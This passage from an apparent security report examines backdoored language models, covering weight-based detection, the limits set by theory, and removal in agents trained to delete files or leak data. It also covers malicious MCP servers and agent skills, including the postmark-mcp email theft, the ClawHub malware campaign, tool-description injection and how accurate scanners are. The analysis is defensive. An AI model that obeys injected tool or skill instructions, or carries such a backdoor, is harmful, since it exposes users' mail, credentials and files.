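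It's unclear whether the method works on models of a useful size, even when the attacker doesn't adapt. None of the main tests used a model above 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5).

The statistic can also rank a trigger first when it no longer works, as happened with a model that had lost its backdoor during further training. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left another backdoor working 97% of the time. The pattern in the weights, like many of Gaperon's features, is a trace of the backdoor rather than what makes it work.

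### If the training data is available

An auditor with the training data can run the filters and outlier detectors described earlier. If Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's statistic flags a suspicious phrase, the auditor can also search the data for every example that contains it and read what the model was trained to do in response. Without the data, the auditor has to try the phrase on the model and may not recognise the harmful behaviour.

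### What theory rules out

Better tools will find more backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. The best-known results are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues.

Their first result applies to every kind of model, provided the auditor can only send queries. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce such a signature, so no feasible number of queries will reveal an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. An auditor who can open the model could still find the added component.

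The second result covers auditors who have all the weights, but only for much simpler models. According to Khilar's summary, it applies to two types of two-layer network, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. In both, the first-layer weights are random and training never changes them. The attacker replaces them with weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. For random Fourier features, finding the pattern is as hard as Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering a secret direction from noisy periodic data. For random ReLU networks, it is as hard as sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates. Researchers believe that both problems are infeasible at the relevant sizes, but nobody has proved it.

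In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano and colleagues studied when a defender can win a game against an attacker who plants a backdoor in a function. The attacker changes what the function does on a randomly chosen trigger, while leaving it the same on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender gets the function and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. One strategy is to learn from other inputs how the function normally behaves, then check whether it behaves that way on this one. Activation-matched fine-tuning follows much the same logic.

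If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

VC stands for the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A confidence of ½ is no better than chance. So the defender does well if the altered inputs are rare and the functions are simple. With realistic computing power, a defender can protect any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. Decision trees are easier to defend than to learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that general programs of moderate size have no efficient defence, assuming a strong form of program obfuscation is possible.

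These results leave open whether hidden behaviour can be found in the language models that people download. Goldwasser and colleagues' first result covers transformers, the networks behind current language models, but it applies to a checker who can only query the model, and the team also has the weights. Their second result doesn't cover transformers. Christiano and colleagues' positive results apply to functions far simpler than a network with billions of weights. The VC dimension of such a network is so large that the formula gives only a weak guarantee unless the trigger is extraordinarily rare. Their negative result means that no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size, but one may still work for the networks that training produces. Their defender also examines an input as it arrives, whereas the team wants to clear a model before using it.

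How the backdoor got into the model also matters. Khilar points out that the proofs of undetectability assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. For an attacker who can only poison training data, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that the model must learn the rule that recognises the trigger, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't get in this way, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct one that did. If this argument is right, it helps against poisoned web pages but not against a stranger who uploads a finished model, because the stranger can set the weights in any way they like.

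### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

A team could skip the search and try to remove any backdoor by retraining the model. In experiments that followed *Sleeper Agents*, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data worked in some cases and failed in others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a newer method for models that generate text, which installs a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away in the hope that this also removes the unknown one.

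Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the idea on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The original backdoors made an agent delete files, transfer money or send data to an outsider when it encountered a certain place name, network address, language or style of writing. Just installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully (15), survived partly (10), or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action (19). The paper presents these figures as numbers of cases, but they are probably percentages, because they add up to the remaining 44%.

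Training away the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. Training the agent to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger weren't there cut the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18.

An attacker can make removal harder by installing several backdoors at once. Installing another backdoor in models that already had two to four erased only about 36% of the originals, but then training away the added backdoor cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases.

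These are good results for a defence that needs no knowledge of the original trigger, but they may not carry over to real attacks. Huang and colleagues trained their backdoored agents to write a recognition phrase whenever they saw a trigger, to measure recognition separately from the harmful action. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase. The original and second backdoors also came from the same short list of triggers and actions, which may have made it easier for one to overwrite the other.

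The researchers found traces of the original trigger in the model's middle layers even after the hidden behaviour had been successfully removed. They don't show whether later training could revive the behaviour, but the backdoor that came back after the pirate training is a reason to worry that it could.

The team would also have no way to confirm that the removal had worked. Huang and colleagues could test it because they knew the original trigger, but the team would see only that the agent behaves normally, as it did before the removal.

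### When a search finds nothing

A working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, because the team can try it on the model and watch what happens. If a search finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, and its strength depends on which backdoors the method can detect.

Suppose that one in 100 models from unknown publishers has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 36 out of 41 backdoored models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a one in 800 chance of being backdoored. This estimate assumes that real backdoors resemble the 41 in the experiment. If an attacker used a kind of trigger that the scanner can't detect, a clean result is no evidence against that attack. Nobody knows what share of backdoors use such triggers, but if half do, the chance is about one in 180.

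## Tool servers and skills that turn an agent against its user

A model without a backdoor can still do harm if it reads malicious instructions or calls a malicious tool. The team's coding agent uses an email tool server and two skills that strangers wrote. The model reads text from all three, and the server's code has access to the team's mail.

### How an agent uses a tool

The model never contacts the tool server directly. The agent program does that, and the protocol's name for it is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the messages that the client and the server exchange. With the team's email server, it would go like this:

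1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name such as send_email, a description in plain English and a schema of the inputs, here a recipient, a subject and a body.
2. The client adds these entries to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers.
3. A developer asks the agent to email a colleague about a failed test. The model compares the request with the descriptions, picks send_email and writes the inputs.
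4. The client may ask the developer to approve the call. It then sends the inputs to the server.
5. The server runs its own code and returns a result, such as "Message sent".
6. The client adds the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next.

The model's only information about send_email comes from the tool's description and result, and the server controls both. The model has no access to the code, and nothing in the protocol guarantees that the code matches the description, so a tool described as sending one email can send two. The safety principles in the Model Context Protocol specification therefore treat every tool as arbitrary code execution, meaning it could do anything the server's permissions allow.

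### Code, text and updates

Malicious code in a tool server takes effect when the model calls a tool. Harmful text in a tool's description can take effect earlier, because the model reads every description in its context, even for tools it never uses. An attacker could write a description that instructs the model to include the contents of a private file whenever it sends a message. The server's code would contain nothing suspicious, since it would only receive what the agent sent. Descriptions from different servers also share one context, so text from a calendar server can affect how the model uses an email server.

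The model also reads the results that tools return. If an email tool returns an incoming message, the model reads text written by the sender, even though the server is not malicious.

The Model Context Protocol's optional annotations are hints about how a tool behaves, and they don't establish that it is safe. A blog post from the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four, which cover whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a client skips approval for tools labelled read-only, a dishonest author can bypass approval by applying that label to a tool that makes changes.

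An update can change the code or the text after a team has approved both. The specification recommends that servers notify clients when the list of tools changes, but only subscribed clients receive the notice, and a dishonest operator can decline to send it. The specification doesn't call for a notice when a tool's code changes but its description stays the same. The list can also vary with the caller's permissions, so a reviewer who connects with a different account may not see the same tools as the developers.

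### How a skill works

A skill is a set of files, with no server of its own, that the agent reads in stages. Each stage gives the skill's author another way to influence what the agent does.

The model uses only a skill's name and description to decide whether it is relevant, so a broad description gets the skill used more often. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that in the ClawHub campaign described below, overbroad descriptions made malicious skills activate for many kinds of task.

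A harmful step in a skill's full instructions, which should be under 5,000 tokens according to the Agent Skills specification, sits in the same list as the useful ones. Reference files are easier to overlook. For example, the PDF skill in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the model reads only when it has a form to fill in. This saves context space, but someone who tests such a skill only by summarising a few PDFs will never see what that file makes the agent do.

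A publisher can change how a skill behaves without changing its files. Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill, money-radar, that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to start by fetching a list of about 60 products from an outside website, and to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the website, even if a team had pinned the skill to a fixed version.

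Unit 42 also points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority. If the agent is logged in to a service, the skill's instructions can make it act there as the user.

### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. One of its employees had written a tool server for it and published the code on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer using the name phanpak published a copy called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

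According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an outside address, so recipients couldn't see that a copy had been sent. Koi's automated system flagged the change, and the company called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 clean versions came out within about two days, and the version number made the package look more established than it was. This doesn't fit very well with the account from Koi, which describes the developer building trust over many versions and then betraying it, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

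The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day, but calls this a "guestimate". It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that about 20% were in active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

The 1,643 figure counts downloads, and a single developer or automated build system can download a package many times. The estimate of 300 organisations relies on a guess that 20% of downloads were in active use, and treats each of those as a separate organisation. Neither figure measures how many emails the outsider received. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* bases the 300 on 15,000 users, but 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, so this is probably a misprint for 1,500.

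Postmark said that it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that it had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. A developer who checked Postmark's official documentation before installing the package would not have found it there.

When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails. Koi and Postmark advised users to remove the package, search their email logs, and treat any password or key emailed during that time as exposed. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

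If the team had used this server and approved every email by hand, the approval screen would have shown the right recipient and text, because the server added the extra address afterwards. Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so comparing tool descriptions would have found no difference. Monitoring network connections might also have missed the copies, since they presumably left through Postmark's own service along with the legitimate mail. Comparing the code of the last two versions would have revealed the new line. Pinning the package at version 1.0.15 would have kept the team safe, but a team that first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code.

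### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run commands, read files and use its owner's online accounts. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that an attack required little more than the time to write the skill, and that ClawHub had no verified identities to distinguish attackers from other new publishers.

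The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. The next day, Koi disclosed the campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. It had audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. Koi (2026) attributed 335 of these to the campaign.

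The 335 skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools, automatic updaters and the like. Their documentation looked professional, and in Antiy's samples it ran to 500–700 lines and was probably written by AI. Under "Prerequisites", it listed a helper program to install before using the skill, but this program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and documents.

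This fake prerequisite was English text in the skill that led to another website, which hosted the malware. The skill itself needed no malicious code, so a static scan that only looked for known malware in its files would have found nothing. The text could persuade a person to run the installer, or get an agent with permission to run commands to do it for them.

The other six malicious skills Koi found used different techniques. Three came with a fake login tool. Two were working search tools for a betting market, with one line among hundreds that gave an outsider control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed that line. The sixth posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

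### Why the counts differ

On 5 February, four days after Koi's disclosure, Antiy reported at least 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them. Koi had counted malicious skills on the marketplace at the time of its audit, whereas Antiy searched ClawHub's upload history, which also included skills that had been removed. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that the campaign tripled in size in four days. By then, ClawHub had taken down most of the malicious skills and had 3,498 skills left.

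Most of the 1,184 skills were no longer listed when Antiy published its count, so it makes no sense to express them as a share of listed skills. *SkillGate* (2026) does this when it describes them as roughly 20% of the total.

Koi's own count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824 by 16 February. The marketplace had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the share Koi had found to be malicious fell from 12% to less than 8%. If the 824 include skills that ClawHub had already removed, the share of malicious skills still on the marketplace was even lower.

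Counts also depend on how researchers treat copies and versions. Suppose an attacker publishes one malicious skill under ten names, with two versions of each, and ClawHub then removes eight of the names. A researcher could correctly count one skill, two names still listed, ten names published or twenty versions. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found 187,423 source records on ClawHub on 31 May, but 67,478 skills when it kept only the latest version of each. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, counting copies under new names separately. Its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so 76 is not an estimate of the total.

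These figures don't measure how many people the attackers robbed. Sixty malicious skills still available when Antiy published its report had 14,285 downloads in total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated their download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate skills.

### Harmless parts that do harm together

A skill's text and its code can each pass a review even though the skill as a whole steals files. Here is a simplified example:

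| Part | What it contains | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "After editing a presentation, run the backup script on it." | Backing up work is sensible |
| Script | Sends whichever file it receives to server A | Many useful programs upload files |
| Both together | Every presentation the user edits goes to server A | Harmless only if the user trusts server A |

A reviewer has to read both the instructions and the script to see what the skill does. Only the script shows where the backup goes, and only the instructions show which files will be sent and that the agent will run the script without a request from the user. If the server that receives the files belongs to the user's own company, the same two parts make a good backup system. A rule against all uploads or all backup instructions would block many legitimate skills.

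*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill that worked this way. Its instructions required a backup step, and the script sent the finished file to a stranger's server. The server's address contained "skillject", so a researcher may have made the skill as a demonstration. The backup step appeared in the procedure for editing an existing presentation, so a tester who only created new ones might never have triggered it.

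Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose translating the written instructions into simple program statements and joining them to the script's code, so that a scanner can follow a file across both. The scanner can then establish that a presentation reaches server A, but someone still has to decide whether the presentation should be sent there.

### Why an agent can't reliably tell documentation from an attack

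An agent can't protect itself by ignoring instructions from tools, because useful documentation is full of them. An email tool's description may include "Write dates as year-month-day" or "Call find_contact before send_email". If the agent ignores these, it will use the tool badly or not at all.

Suppose the description also includes the instruction "Call archive_message after send_email". This might satisfy a company's record-keeping rules, or it might give a stranger a copy of every email. That depends on who runs the archive and whether the user wants one, and the model can't verify either from the description. An attacker can add a sentence claiming that the company requires the archive, but the model can't verify that either.

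The model receives the user's request and the tool's description as parts of a single sequence of tokens. The client can label where each part came from, and developers can train a model to give the user's words more weight. These measures help when a description plainly contradicts the request, but much less when the harmful step looks like a normal part of the task, because the user hasn't said how to do the task.

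The problem is worse with skills, because a user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the agent is not malicious and carries out the skill's content faithfully, which is why the attack works. A model may well refuse a blatant request to send a private key to a stranger, but relying on this would be unwise. *SkillGate* cites experiments by Schmotz and colleagues in which coding agents were broadly susceptible to several kinds of payload delivered through skill files.

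### Proposed remedies and their limits

The protocol's main safeguard is human approval. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show the inputs before sending them, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Approval works best against harmful text, because a user who checks the inputs can see a private file in them. It does little against harmful code, as postmark-mcp showed. People who approve hundreds of calls a day also stop reading them.

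A client could also save the tool descriptions a team has approved and block the server if they change. This has become somewhat easier since July 2026, when a new version of the protocol, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), called for servers to list their tools in a consistent order. But if someone else hosts the server, they can change its code without changing its tool descriptions.

*ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub skills, proposes four protections:

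- A permission manifest lists what a skill may access. It has to be enforced by something other than the model, since the model is what the attacker is trying to mislead. It can also be accurate and still allow theft. A PowerPoint skill with online backup needs to read presentations and connect to the internet, and a thief needs nothing more.
- Cryptographic integrity checks detect later changes, but Koi's 335 fake-prerequisite skills would have passed them if their publishers had uploaded them in that form.
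- Secret scoping gives each skill only the credentials it needs. This would have defeated the fake weather tool, which had no need for the agent's stored keys, but an email tool can't work without access to email.
- Confirmation of each action has the same limits as approval of tool calls.

Unit 42 recommends checking who published a skill, reading its source files line by line, and comparing its network connections with its documentation. Money-radar shows that reading the files isn't enough, because its list of products was on a website and could change the day after the review. Comparing its connections with its documentation would not have exposed it either, because its instructions named the website.

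The Agentic AI Foundation recommends limiting what a server can do and enforcing those limits somewhere the operator controls, instead of relying on the agent to behave well. A server's access token should cover only what its tools need, and reads and writes should go through separate paths. In the foundation's example, GitHub runs a read-only MCP server and passes every change to a separate job with its own permissions. A gateway between the agent and its servers determines which tools the agent can see.

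The team could use the same idea against a malicious email server. If the agent only has to send test reports, its server doesn't need access to the inbox. A separate program could hold the password for the mail service and reject any message addressed to someone outside an approved list. This program has to check the finished message after it leaves the tool server, because the agent's request lists only the intended recipient and wouldn't reveal a blind copy added by the server. But somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent can't write to a new customer until they have updated it.

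## How accurately scanners find malicious skills

The team with the coding agent can scan the PDF skill's folder before installing it. Cisco, Tencent, Snyk and Sentry offer scanners made for skills. Published accuracy figures make a poor basis for choosing between them, because Cisco's scanner caught anywhere from 2.5% to 96% of the malicious skills in different tests.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

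In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two public registries that index skills on GitHub, then narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Skills | Share later confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Flagged by the static scan | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Showed suspicious behaviour in the sandbox | 762 | 20.6% |
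| Confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | |

The static scan searched for 14 patterns, such as reading a password file or downloading a script and immediately running it. The researchers used pattern-matching rules to check the code. They also used GPT-5.2 to check the written instructions, because an attacker can phrase a harmful instruction in many ways.

The researchers ran all 4,287 flagged skills in a sandbox, each in its own isolated container with fake passwords and keys. Monitoring software recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. They started each skill three to five times, using its documented commands and inputs that a language model had written from its description. Each container stopped after 60 seconds. A skill went on to manual review if it sent the fake credentials out, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code or tried to gain administrator rights.

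Two researchers read the logs and code of all 762 skills that did any of this and confirmed only those both thought were at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were harmless tools that handle sensitive things for good reason, such as password managers and network security testing programs.

The static flags were correct 3.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the sandbox flags. The paper reports a much larger gap, with 99.6% precision for its complete pipeline and at most 1.1% for Cisco's static scanner, but these two figures aren't comparable. The 99.6% comes from a test on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. The malicious ones were drawn from the 157 that the pipeline had already confirmed, and the harmless ones from skills that its static scan had passed, so the pipeline was very likely to classify them correctly. The 1.1% assumes that Cisco's scanner caught every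 malicious skill. Such a scanner would have at least 50% precision on an evenly split test set, so the 1.1% must come from a collection in which malicious skills are rare.

### Why 157 is a minimum

Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that the static scan had passed, apart from a small sample used for testing, so the count leaves out any malicious skill that matched none of the 14 patterns.

The 60-second limit also hid some attacks. To estimate how many, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that the static scan had flagged but they hadn't confirmed as malicious. They judged that 1.9% of the sample were attacks that need more than one session to work, which would mean about 78 more malicious skills among the 4,130. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools.

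The remaining 93.2%, about 3,850 skills, contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, conditions that the sandbox never met. These skills are better counted as cases the sandbox couldn't settle, because nobody saw them do anything harmful, and harmless programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. If all of them are malicious, the true total is some 25 times the published one.

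The 157 skills also make a poor test set for other scanners. One publisher uploaded 85 of them, each posing as a different company's product and all containing the same 26 lines of text. A scanner that only searched for those lines would have a recall of 54%.

In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the result but could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills. The published pipeline detected 6 of those 57. They don't explain the drop. One possible explanation is that some attackers' servers had shut down, since a skill that can't fetch its payload does nothing in a sandbox.

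### A test set of almost 8,000 skills

Testers need many known malicious skills to measure recall properly. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 for *MalSkillBench*, published in June 2026. They recovered 703 from public registries, often from old versions in the file history, and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214 by adding known attack patterns to copies of legitimate skills.

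The researchers aimed to cover all 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and hiding place. They discarded any generated skill whose attack still didn't work in their sandbox after three rewrites. To confirm that harmful code had worked, they usually relied on a recorded event, such as a connection to the address the skill was supposed to contact. Harmful instructions that only change what the agent says leave no such record, so the researchers used a separate language model to judge from the agent's reply whether the attack had worked. About 95% of the generated skills with harmful code passed, compared with 76% of those with harmful instructions.

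Two researchers then checked 300 generated skills by hand and agreed that all of them were malicious. But *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), which tested scanners on several collections, found two generated skills in the benchmark that were labelled malicious but had nothing malicious in their files. They were found in a review of skills that scanners had missed, which wouldn't have caught a mislabelled skill that every scanner flagged.

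### Harmful code and harmful instructions

The table shows recall by attack type for the four scanner settings for which Guo and colleagues report it. In the mixed attacks, the instructions prepare something that a script then uses. The false-positive rates come from 4,000 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Harmful code | Harmful instructions | Mixed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
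| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, static rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

Sentry detects 98.4% of the malicious skills in the whole benchmark, and this rate hardly falls for harmful instructions. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says the strongest scanner catches 98.4% of harmful code but does far worse on harmful instructions. Sentry's high detection rate comes with 937 false alarms on the 4,000 harmless skills.

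The drop is real for the other scanners. Harmful code eventually has to do something concrete, such as open a connection or read a key, and a scanner can look for that. Harmful instructions are hard for both scanners and agents to recognise, because honest skills also give the agent a role, tell it how to answer or make it install a helper program. The results were worst for skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. To recognise such a skill, a scanner has to determine whether the instructions serve the skill's advertised task. This can be a close call, as with Money-radar, the skill that made agents use its publisher's referral links.

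This weakness matters because attackers put much of the harmful content in the instructions. Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful or suspicious elements in the 157 skills they studied, with 84.2% in the main instruction files and only 8.5% in scripts. Some of the elements in the instruction files were commands for the agent to run, which are not the kind that scanners find hardest to detect.

### How the choice of skills changes the ranking

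The antivirus service VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full benchmark, but 87.9% of the 703 real attacks, which came from public registries. Judged on those 703 alone, it would rank among the best scanners for skills. Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% of the full set and 77.2% of the registry skills, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 86.6% and 74.0%.

Real attacks have been very similar so far. Two accounts uploaded 81% of the 703 skills, and 86.3% used the fake-prerequisite trick from the ClawHub campaign. These skills lead to known malware, which antivirus products are good at recognising. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials in other ways. The published totals imply that it caught about 7% of the malicious skills from outside the registries.

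The 87.9% figure is a fair guide if attackers keep delivering the same kind of malware, but it may be too high for a new campaign, because antivirus companies had months to learn about the old one before the test. The 21.6% figure gives a lot of weight to attacks that are rare or unknown in practice. For example, only 12 of the 703 real skills tried to change the agent's goals, role or answers instead of attacking the computer, while the generated set contains 940 such skills.

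### Doubts about the samples

One language model wrote all the generated skills, and an experienced attacker might write something quite different. Guo and colleagues kept only attacks that worked in a sandbox within six minutes, so the benchmark barely measures how well scanners find payloads that wait for a date or detect the sandbox. They also counted a harmful instruction as verified if the agent noticed it and refused to follow it. This probably helps scanners that use a language model, since another model had already recognised some of the test cases as harmful.

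The harmless set is more of a problem. It contains the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the marketplace's own screening, and the researchers don't report checking them by hand. According to Wang and colleagues, that screening uses VirusTotal. It is unsurprising, then, that VirusTotal raised only four false alarms on these skills, since ClawHub had presumably already removed or held back many of the skills that VirusTotal flags.

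Some of the 4,000 skills may also be malicious. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among about 37,900 from ClawHub, and at that rate the 4,000 would include about 24. In that case, at most about 24 of Sentry's 937 apparent false alarms would be correct, but all four of VirusTotal's could be.

Other collections of harmless skills give very different false-positive rates. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's static scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, after using separate data to set how many alerts count as a flag. The scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills and flagged 55% of the harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different benchmark despite its name, tested scanners on skills from sources reserved for testing. No scanner in that test combined high recall with few false alarms. Cisco's scanner, run without an outside service, caught 2.5%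 of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 62.4%.

### What static rules can reach

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) investigates the limits of static scanning. Its tool scores each skill from 0 to 100 based on suspicious keywords, unusual byte patterns, the path of sensitive data through the code, odd combinations of libraries, and mismatches between what a skill claims to do and what its code does. The path of sensitive data has the most weight in the score because harmless code rarely reads a secret, encodes it and sends it away.

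Researchers tested one scanner on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they had made by inserting payloads into real skills. A malicious skill had about a 93% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. At the chosen threshold, however, the scanner flagged only 62% of the malicious skills.

Its recall varied a great deal by attack type:

- It caught 26 of 28 skills that send data to an outsider.
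- It caught 5 of 12 with harmful instructions, and these were skills that also contained blocks of code.
- It caught none of the 11 that delete or damage the user's files. A command that deletes a project folder looks the same as one that clears out temporary files, and only the choice of folder makes it harmful.

With so few examples, the last two results are rough. Zero out of 11 is compatible with a true recall of up to 24%.

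The paper reports precision of 63.4% from a single run and 89.4% from cross-validation (repeated tests on different parts of the data), with almost the same recall. These figures imply false-positive rates of about 5% and 1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues didn't run any other scanner on their skills, so we can't tell from their 62% whether the tool is better or worse than Cisco's or Sentry's.

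### Adding a language model

Wang and colleagues built MalSkills, a tool that uses rules and a language model to extract sensitive operations, such as reading a key or contacting a server, from all of a skill's files. The tool then links these operations in a graph that shows which data flows where, and a model checks whether the linked operations make sense for the skill. MalSkills can therefore connect an instruction in one file with a script in another.

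Wang and colleagues compared MalSkills with five other tools on the same 100 malicious skills from ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. The tools that need a language model all used the same one, so the scores can be compared. MalSkills caught 92% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner caught 96% and wrongly flagged 23%. Liu and colleagues' pipeline, the only one of the six with a sandbox, caught 9% and wrongly flagged 10%. This result is weak evidence against sandboxes in general, since Wang and colleagues point out that the pipeline was made for a survey, and its static scan discards skills before they reach the sandbox.

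Several studies each ran a tool with and without its language model, which comes closer to isolating the model's contribution than comparing different products does.

| Tool | Test | Recall without the model | Recall with it | False-positive rate without | False-positive rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Guo and colleagues | 35.6% | 92.7% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| Sentry | Guo and colleagues | 28.7% | 98.4% | 13.7% | 23.4% |
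| Cisco | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 85% | 55% | 67% |
| MalSkills, final judgement only | Wang and colleagues | 82% | 92% | 49% | 5% |

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the model found many more attacks but also raised more false alarms. In MalSkills it mainly removed false alarms, probably because its job there is to judge a short list of operations that other steps have extracted. When Wang and colleagues removed the extraction rules and left the model to find the operations itself, there were no false alarms, but recall fell to 27%. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, by contrast, the model made both the detection and false-alarm rates of Cisco's scanner worse. That test used a small model with 8 billion parameters and a different rule for turning the scanner's output into a verdict.

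How many malicious skills a scanner catches can depend heavily on the model it uses. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6% of the malicious skills in one collection with Qwen3.6, 47.4% with GPT-5.4 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. Elsewhere in the comparison, its recall stayed between 79% and 97% with all three models. A team that switches to a cheaper model should therefore retest the scanner before relying on its published recall.

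A sandbox run doesn't depend on how an attacker worded a skill, but it misses anything that doesn't happen during the run. It also raises false alarms, as Liu and colleagues' 605 rejected skills show. None of these studies compares a well-built sandbox with the best language-model scanners on the same skills.

### When malicious skills are rare

In a registry, almost every skill is harmless, so a scanner's precision is far lower there than on an evenly split test set. If a collection holds m malicious and b harmless skills, and a scanner has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

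precision = r·m / (r·m + f·b)

Take the collection that Liu and colleagues examined and suppose that their 157 malicious skills were all there were. That leaves 98,223 harmless ones. A scanner with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, better than any scanner in Guo and colleagues' test, would raise

- 0.98 × 157 ≈ 154 correct alarms
- 0.02 × 98,223 ≈ 1,964 false alarms

If a scanner raised 2,118 alarms and only 154 were for malicious skills, its precision would be about 7%. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 350 hours to check them all.

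Sentry's measured rates would produce about 23,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.7%. Researchers often rank scanners by F1, which can hide this problem. In Guo and colleagues' test, a tool that flagged every skill had an F1 score of 66.4%, while VirusTotal, with four false alarms, scored 35.5%. *SkillGate* points out that a tool with a high false-positive rate can also get a respectable F1 on a test set where harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones.

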